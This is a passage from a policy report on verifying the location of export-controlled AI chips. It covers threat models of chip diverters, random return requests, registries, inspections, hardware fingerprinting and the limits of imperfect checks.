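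The sample can be small. If 5% of the registered chips have left the country, the chance that 60 random requests include at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The burden on honest owners should be modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But random requests to send in chips can't find a chip that was never in the registry, for example because a state made it domestically or smuggled it in before the agreement. States would probably prefer to send their chips to a neutral organisation rather than a rival's embassy.

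Avellar and Grunewald think export controls could serve as a trial run for checks under a later agreement. The trial would be more useful for testing the technology than for learning how states behave, because a data centre in Johor that refuses a check may lose its supplier, whereas a government that makes its own chips can refuse and face mainly diplomatic pressure.

### When secrecy is lawful

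Many honest holders also want to conceal where their chips are. The servers are expensive, so a public list of addresses would help thieves. Customers may not want competitors to know where they train their models or how much computing power they rent. Royce Tan, an analyst in Kuala Lumpur, told The Star that most Malaysian operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators only provide the building and power, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

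Armed forces have a further reason for secrecy, because an enemy that knew which data centre ran a military system could attack the building, its power supply or its network connections. Baker accepts that data-centre locations could be sensitive and that inspections might help spies and saboteurs. But he points out that nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

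This precedent shows that rivals can accept such disclosure, but they took time to do so. The Soviet Union rejected inspections under the first arms limitation agreements in the 1970s because it feared espionage. Baker also thinks states would probably tolerate less burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they currently give AI security a lower priority. A government might therefore refuse to disclose a site for reasons unrelated to cheating.

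A company worried about theft can usually tell a regulator where its chips are if the regulator keeps the location secret, but an evader has to deceive the regulator. A lawful holder is therefore more likely to ask for confidentiality or withhold an answer, while an evader is more likely to need a false one. This distinction is less useful when the holder distrusts the regulator. For example, a foreign defence ministry may fear the US government more than it fears thieves, and may use decoys that are legal in its own country.

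A check could protect most companies' confidentiality by revealing only what the rule requires. A timed check can show that a chip is outside China without giving its address. For the 12,000,000 limit, an independent auditor could examine a data centre's customer contracts and network connections, then tell BIS only whether the centre is above the limit. Avellar and Grunewald discuss accrediting outside auditors, but no such system exists yet. Tan also wants a confidential way for Malaysian data centres to report to the authorities. Honest operators would lose little under these arrangements, but an evader would have to deceive an auditor who could see the relevant records.

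Military sites would need more negotiation. A country-level check might be acceptable for chips that can safely answer a landmark server, but many military computers aren't connected to the internet. Random return requests could work for some of them, because the owner sends out a chip without admitting an inspector or revealing which building it came from. Under a nuclear Additional Protocol, a state that can't give inspectors access to a suspected site must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy them at nearby locations or by other means. An AI agreement could borrow that approach, but inspectors might still be unable to tell a secret military data centre from one that was breaking the agreement.

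## Building threat models from motives

Engineers who design a location check need a threat model, which is a description of who might attack the check, what they want, what they can spend and how much they fear getting caught. Engineers can infer much of this from the attackers' motives. A company that could save $800 a year per chip in tax will spend far less on deception than one that stands to lose a $3 million server, and the first company usually has more to fear from exposure.

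### Three classes of adversary

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) proposed three levels of threat for controls built into AI chips in general. It defines an adversary as anyone who tries to get around such a control, including a company otherwise friendly to the US government. Brass and Aarne's IAPS report then applied the levels to location checks.

| Class | Resources | Fear of discovery | Protection needed | Examples |
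|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Low | Strong | Basic security | US technology companies |
| Covertly adversarial | Moderate to high | Prefers not to get caught | Exceptionally secure software or hardware | Shell companies, Huawei, the Russian internet company VK |
| Openly adversarial | High | None | Provably secure software or hardware | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies |

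IAPS thinks that even satellite navigation, which is easy to spoof, would probably be enough for minimally adversarial companies, because they gain little from cheating and fear punishment. It doubts that any current timing method could reliably locate chips held by the other two classes. Openly adversarial holders would still have to build and maintain their deception, and would sometimes make mistakes.

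The report is less consistent about covertly adversarial holders. It calls for exceptional security against them in its table, but later concludes that an imperfect check would probably deter them because they would struggle to keep a false location believable all the time. Both statements can hold only if the gain from cheating is modest.

### Where the classes fit badly

Each class pairs a level of resources with a level of fear of exposure, but many holders don't fit these pairings. CNAS defines the lowest class by how little its members would spend on an attack, so US technology companies belong there even though they have plenty of money. A shell company has few resources and little fear, because its owners can close it and open another. IAPS puts shell companies in the same class as Huawei, which can't be replaced that way. But BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, so exposure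 threatens Huawei less than it threatens a company that can still buy American chips freely.

Avellar and Grunewald instead sort adversaries by role into state-linked organisations that want restricted computing power, commercial buyers that use shell companies, and firms whose main business is brokering illegal sales. These categories are more stable because a broker's role stays the same when the rules change, but they give less information about what anyone would spend on a false signal.

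The bigger difficulty is that a holder's behaviour depends on what happens to it if it tells the truth. CNAS calls its three levels "contexts", which allows for this because the same company can be in different contexts. The IAPS table presents the levels as types of actor, so a designer who uses it might choose a level of security from the holder's name alone.

### What each motive requires

The table starts from the motive, and only its first row rests on court cases. The rows on shutdown and tax describe what holders would need if someone introduced a region lock or a safety tax. The last row covers rules that are new or only proposed.

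| Motive | Who lies | False claim needed | For how long | For how many chips | Gain | Fear of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding smuggling | Reseller, front company or declared data centre | A named site on paper; for a timed check, "not in China" or no answer | Until the buyer pays, or as long as the liar wants new orders | From a few servers to thousands | The price gap in China and future sales | High for an established company, low for a shell company |
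| Avoiding shutdown | Whoever runs the chip | Any permitted place, since silence would stop the chip | At every check for the chip's working life | Every locked chip in a forbidden place | Up to the share of the chip's value that the lock threatens | Low in China, except that exposure stops the chip |
| Avoiding a safety tax | A lawful company | A named site where the tax is lower | Every tax year, and as long as auditors can reopen the returns | Possibly all its chips | The difference in tax rates | High |
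| Avoiding other scrutiny | A data centre with restricted customers, or a government | Several separate sites, or no answer | As long as the customer stays or the rule applies | Enough to get below a limit | A customer, a licence avoided or a secret kept | High for a company, varied for a government |

The designer needs to know which kind of claim a check must test, because a check that works well for one kind may be useless for another. A fast reply to a landmark server in Singapore rules out the chip being in Shenzhen, but CAIS Action Fund puts the precision of such checks at about 50 miles, too coarse to confirm a named building. Such a reply also can't show whether three sites in Malaysia are working as one.

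The number of chips a holder has to lie about also depends on the motive. An operator that rents 900 H100s to Chinese companies is 143 chips over the BIS limit on computing power for restricted customers. It would have to misdescribe only those 143, and all of them may be where it says they are. A smuggler who has sent away a whole shipment has to account for every chip in it.

### One data centre under three rules

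Suppose a Malaysian company runs a real data centre in Johor. It bought 100 servers with eight B300s each, secretly moved 20 of them to Shenzhen, and rents them out there. It tells its suppliers that all 100 are in Johor. It also wants to buy 100 more, from which it expects to make $5 million. (The company and its figures are invented.)

If the check only reports, the 20 servers keep running whatever the verifier learns. If the company answered truthfully, it would lose its suppliers, and therefore the $5 million, and have to pay any penalty. The easiest and safest course is to let the 20 servers go unresponsive and blame the network. But the manufacturer might refuse to ship the new servers until the old ones respond. The company would then lose the $5 million by staying silent too, and it might pay for a false signal if it could find a cheap and safe one. It would fall somewhere between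 minimally and covertly adversarial.

A region lock makes silence useless for the servers in Shenzhen, but the company, unlike a Chinese buyer, could bring them back to Johor. Suppose each server is worth $3 million over its remaining life in Shenzhen and $900,000 in Johor, in line with the earlier figures for Chinese asking prices and American rents. If the lock works four times out of five, leaving a server in Shenzhen is worth $600,000 on average, so the company would do better to bring it back. A false location that always worked would be worth $2.1 million more per server than bringing it back, or $42 million for 20 servers, on top of the $5 million in future profit.

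The company can now justify spending about nine times as much, and would probably hire people with the skill to attack the check. If a server were worth the same in both places, the lock would give the company no reason to lie.

If BIS then puts the company on the Entity List, the company loses the $5 million, but the $42 million still depends on the false signal. The company may fear a Malaysian prosecutor, but it has no American supply left to protect and less reason to hide what it is doing. It is now most of the way to being openly adversarial, although it has no more engineers than before.

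A tax would have a different effect. Suppose Malaysia charged $0.50 for each hour a chip runs and Thailand charged $0.40. The company could save $512,000 a year by claiming that its 640 chips in Johor were in Thailand, if each chip ran for 8,000 hours. But it has told BIS and its suppliers that those chips are in Johor, so officials who compared records would find the contradiction. A company with lenders and audited accounts would probably pay the Malaysian tax.

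The tax would also make the smuggling more expensive to hide. Because the company declared that the 160 chips in Shenzhen were in Johor, it would owe Malaysia up to $640,000 a year on them. It could say that they were switched off, which would be consistent with chips that don't respond to a report-only check, but not with chips that send the regular false answers a lock requires.

The consequences of failing a location check can also change after the chips are sold. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a version of the Chip Security Act under which the Commerce and Defense Departments would lead work on additional features. The government could make features such as tamper protection or throttling mandatory within two years. A check designed for companies that risk only being reported might then have to withstand companies trying to keep their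 chips from being throttled.

### When fear is enough

Holders are deterred from lying when the expected loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. A lawful company that could save a little tax by lying would risk losing its chip supply, so a location check needs only a moderate chance of exposing the lie to deter it. Making the check harder to defeat would add little deterrence.

For companies that inspectors can visit, CNAS suggests making chips tamper-evident, so that interference leaves permanent traces that a yearly inspection could find. Traces on a chip in Shenzhen would not deter anyone, because no US inspector will see them. That chip would have to be tamper-proof, meaning that its protection holds without inspection. CNAS estimated in 2024 that adequate hardware security would take leading companies 18 months to four years.

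*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that doesn't rely on deterrence. It assumes a hostile operator who owns the chip and controls its software, network and power supply. It proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the chip answers checks through a mobile cell that a licensed carrier runs at the approved site. Each successful check gives the chip a short "lease" to keep working. If the operator blocks the radio, the lease runs out and the chip stops until it passes another check.

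A chip that is where its holder reports would fail about one location check in a thousand, so the system flags a chip only if it has failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. If the failures are independent, a correctly reported chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine. In simulations, the system rejected every answer that an attacker relayed from 300 km away.

The design is promising but far from being a product. The simulations used one chip per cell and left out several of the protections, including a comparison with the carrier's records. Every new chip would need a radio, and every approved site would need a cell. The design also assumes that nobody can break into the chip's package, which is the hardest part to guarantee when the attacker is a state.

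If the holder doesn't fear punishment and the hardware isn't secure enough to prevent falsification, officials can still put pressure on suppliers. For instance, they can have distributors hold a trader's new orders until the trader's earlier chips have responded to a location check.

A shell company planning to close after one deal would escape even this, but a refundable deposit could still penalize it. In the earlier invented example, a diverter buys a server for 100 and sells it for 150. If the diverter has no assets that the authorities can take, the deal is profitable on average as long as the risk of losing the server is below 33%. A deposit of 100, lost if the authorities catch the diversion, would lower that limit to 20%. Honest small resellers would have to tie up their money too, so a deposit makes most sense for new customers with large orders.

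### What registries, requests and inspections add

A chip registry makes it harder to choose a false location, though it verifies nothing by itself. If a chip is registered in Johor, its responses to location checks have to be consistent with Johor. IAPS cites research in which attackers shifted a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and escaped detection 74% of the time, succeeding more often over shorter distances. Johor is about 2,600 km from Shenzhen. IAPS therefore thinks diverters would need chips registered near their true location, which are much harder to obtain in quantity.

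A registry's accuracy depends on regular updates. Avellar and Grunewald want it to include chips that companies re-export from third countries, but they doubt that every foreign government and company would cooperate. Part of the record-keeping already exists, because data centres that BIS approves as Data Center Validated End Users have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald rate five ways of checking where chips are after delivery. "High" means a method is difficult for any of their three kinds of adversary to evade, and "medium" means a sophisticated adversary could find a way around it. The last two columns draw on their descriptions.

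| Check | Effectiveness | Access to the site | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed check | High | Not invasive | Frequent evidence about chips that are running | Can't see chips in transit or storage |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | Evidence about one chip, even if it is switched off | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | A view of the whole building | Labour, cost and staged visits |
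| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Continuous watch on the declared racks | Synthetic video |
| Guided video tour | Medium | Relatively invasive | A look at racks the auditor chooses | Synthetic video, and no view between tours |

Two researchers based these ratings on their own judgement and did not test the methods. "High" looks generous for the timed check, since the same paper describes ways to distort it and IAPS expects skilled attackers to succeed. The rating is easier to defend if a registry and a dense network of landmark servers support the check, as Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

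Inspections can catch what other checks miss if inspectors do more than read labels. After the staged visits alleged in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to compare the names and credentials of the people present with a list sent in advance. Inspectors should also test whether the equipment works. They can screen chips by serial number first, then power them on and confirm each chip's identity using its cryptographic key, which a replica doesn't have.

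Return requests cover a gap in the timed check. A company can say that a chip isn't responding because it is in a warehouse, but it should still be able to send the chip to an embassy. Avellar and Grunewald would require the company to use a large courier firm, which makes it harder to send the chip from another country unnoticed. Officials could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime. If officials requested 14 chips at random from the company in Johor, which has moved a fifth of its chips, they would have a 96% chance of picking at least one that is in Shenzhen. If the company had moved only 1%, they would need to request about 300 for a similar chance.

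Video costs less than a visit but is easier to fake. The auditor can place each fixed camera in view of another, which would record any tampering. On a guided video tour, an employee carries the camera and follows instructions the company couldn't have prepared for, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Both methods suit an operator that fears exposure and would rather avoid monthly visits.

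Avellar and Grunewald would add periodic video to continuous timed checks and targeted visits, because evasion is harder when a diverter has to defeat several checks. If three checks each had an independent 50% chance of catching a diverter, the diverter would get past all three only one time in eight. Real checks are less independent. A corrupt site manager could help a diverter pass both the video tour and the inspection, but would find it harder to make a missing chip respond to a landmark server.

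### Recognising a chip by its hardware

If somebody extracted a chip's secret key, a computer in Johor could pass a timed check on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. The security features holding the key were not designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip, according to *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by small manufacturing differences.

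Before the sale, someone would run a program on every chip and record the results. The program makes different parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. A landmark server could later send the chip an unpredictable number as the program's starting point, time the reply and compare the result with the record.

Tee and Happel tried this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud service. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. When they used the better match of two runs, they identified every chip correctly, and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval was 98.5%.

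That is a strong result for a small test, but it doesn't show that the method would work for the 100,000 or more chips that Nvidia's location software already covers. At that scale, an error rate of 1.2% would mean about 1,200 wrong matches in a single round, and more chips would probably make close matches more common. Tee and Happel also want tests of whether a chip's fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes.

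Timing may be the harder problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, over 100 times as long as a signal needs to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the location would be uncertain by 2,900 km, more than the distance between the two cities. An attacker who found a faster way to run the program could also use the time saved to hide extra distance. The experiment measured how well the program recognises chips, not how precisely it could locate them.

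Few diverters would attack a chip's key. A reseller facing a report-only check has easier options, such as not responding. Fingerprints would matter mainly against a government or company trying to keep expensive chips from being locked. They would not help with unregistered chips already in China, because the owners would have no reason to let anyone record the fingerprints.

### Is an imperfect check worth having?

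IAPS argues that "something is better than nothing" and compares a location check to a spam filter, which is useful even though skilled spammers get through. Mulligan similarly writes that an early warning could help BIS act faster and raise the risk for smugglers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy doubts that the checks would achieve their goal, because location technology can be brittle and nobody has tested it at scale.

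The spam comparison is imperfect because smugglers vary in scale more than spam messages do, so a check that stops nine smugglers out of ten might still miss most of the smuggled chips. In Epoch AI's count of alleged diversions, two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power, and a check that caught only careless small traders would miss most of it. But large operations also tend to involve people with something to lose, such as a Super Micro co-founder, and an imperfect check could still deter them.

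The case for an imperfect check is strongest if officials treat it as an addition to existing controls. It becomes weaker if they relax other controls because they trust the check. Suppose a country imports 10,000 controlled chips a year and diverters send 10% of them to China. A check that prevents half of this reduces diversion from 1,000 chips to 500. If American officials are so reassured that they allow 30,000 chips, 1,500 will be diverted, more than before the check existed. In general, if a check prevents a share *e* of diversion and nothing else changes, officials can let exports grow by a factor of up to

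1 / (1 − *e*)

before the number of diverted chips exceeds the original level. A check that prevents half allows exports to double, and one that prevents 90% allows them to grow tenfold. Nobody knows *e* for any real location check, which is a good reason to expand exports slowly.

O'Gara and colleagues expect governments to need extremely high confidence in such technology before they roll back export controls, and to want several layers of protection even then. The same reasoning applies if good checks only lead the US government not to extend controls to more countries, because exports that would otherwise have ended would continue.

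Officials could also mistake a clean result for evidence about chips they never checked. Avellar and Grunewald illustrate this danger with the early nuclear inspections in Iraq. A location system might confirm that every registered chip in Malaysia was in place while unregistered chips moved through the same port. To guard against this, BIS would have to compare the registry with sales and shipping records and keep following up on tips.

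The results of location checks matter only if someone acts on them. Winter-Levy, an analyst quoted in Transformer, said the checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this might not last. The November 2026 rule suggests that the government still cares. But a holder deciding whether to invest in deception might bet on another change of policy.

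### Where diversion might move

Some buyers blocked by a check will get computing power another way. If a check stops 60% of the diversion of new chips but half of the blocked buyers find equivalent computing power elsewhere, the net reduction is 30%.

A timed check might push more diverters to move chips before anyone connects them, but most already do, so transit is the least convincing example of displacement.

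Rented computing is a more likely alternative. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* points out that a chip at the same location in Singapore might serve either an American company's regional customers or a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A move from smuggling to renting would still be a partial success for Washington, because an operator in Singapore can cut off a customer and US officials can put pressure on the operator. Neither works for a server in Shenzhen. The limit on computing power for restricted customers also now covers large rentals.

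Older chips would be harder to deal with, because neither Nvidia's software nor the Chip Security Act fully covers them. A buyer who can't get B300s without a location check might look for used H100s. It takes about 27 H100s to match the total processing performance of one server with eight B300s, so the buyer would need more electricity, space and effort.

A threat model might also include gaming cards. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, the Earthmade indictment covers servers with Nvidia's consumer RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, as well as A100s and H100s. Their own system would not cover consumer cards in homes. In 2024, CNAS suggested that limited built-in controls on consumer cards might be useful if the government restricted their export, but it preferred that manufacturers make the cards less suitable for AI.

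Prices in China could help show whether buyers are avoiding monitored chips, because older, unmonitored chips should then become more expensive relative to new ones. But by mid-2026 the price of A100 servers had already risen faster than that of B300 servers, even though no location requirement was in force. A general shortage can produce the same pattern, so officials would need to compare prices before and after a requirement began and account for changes in supply.
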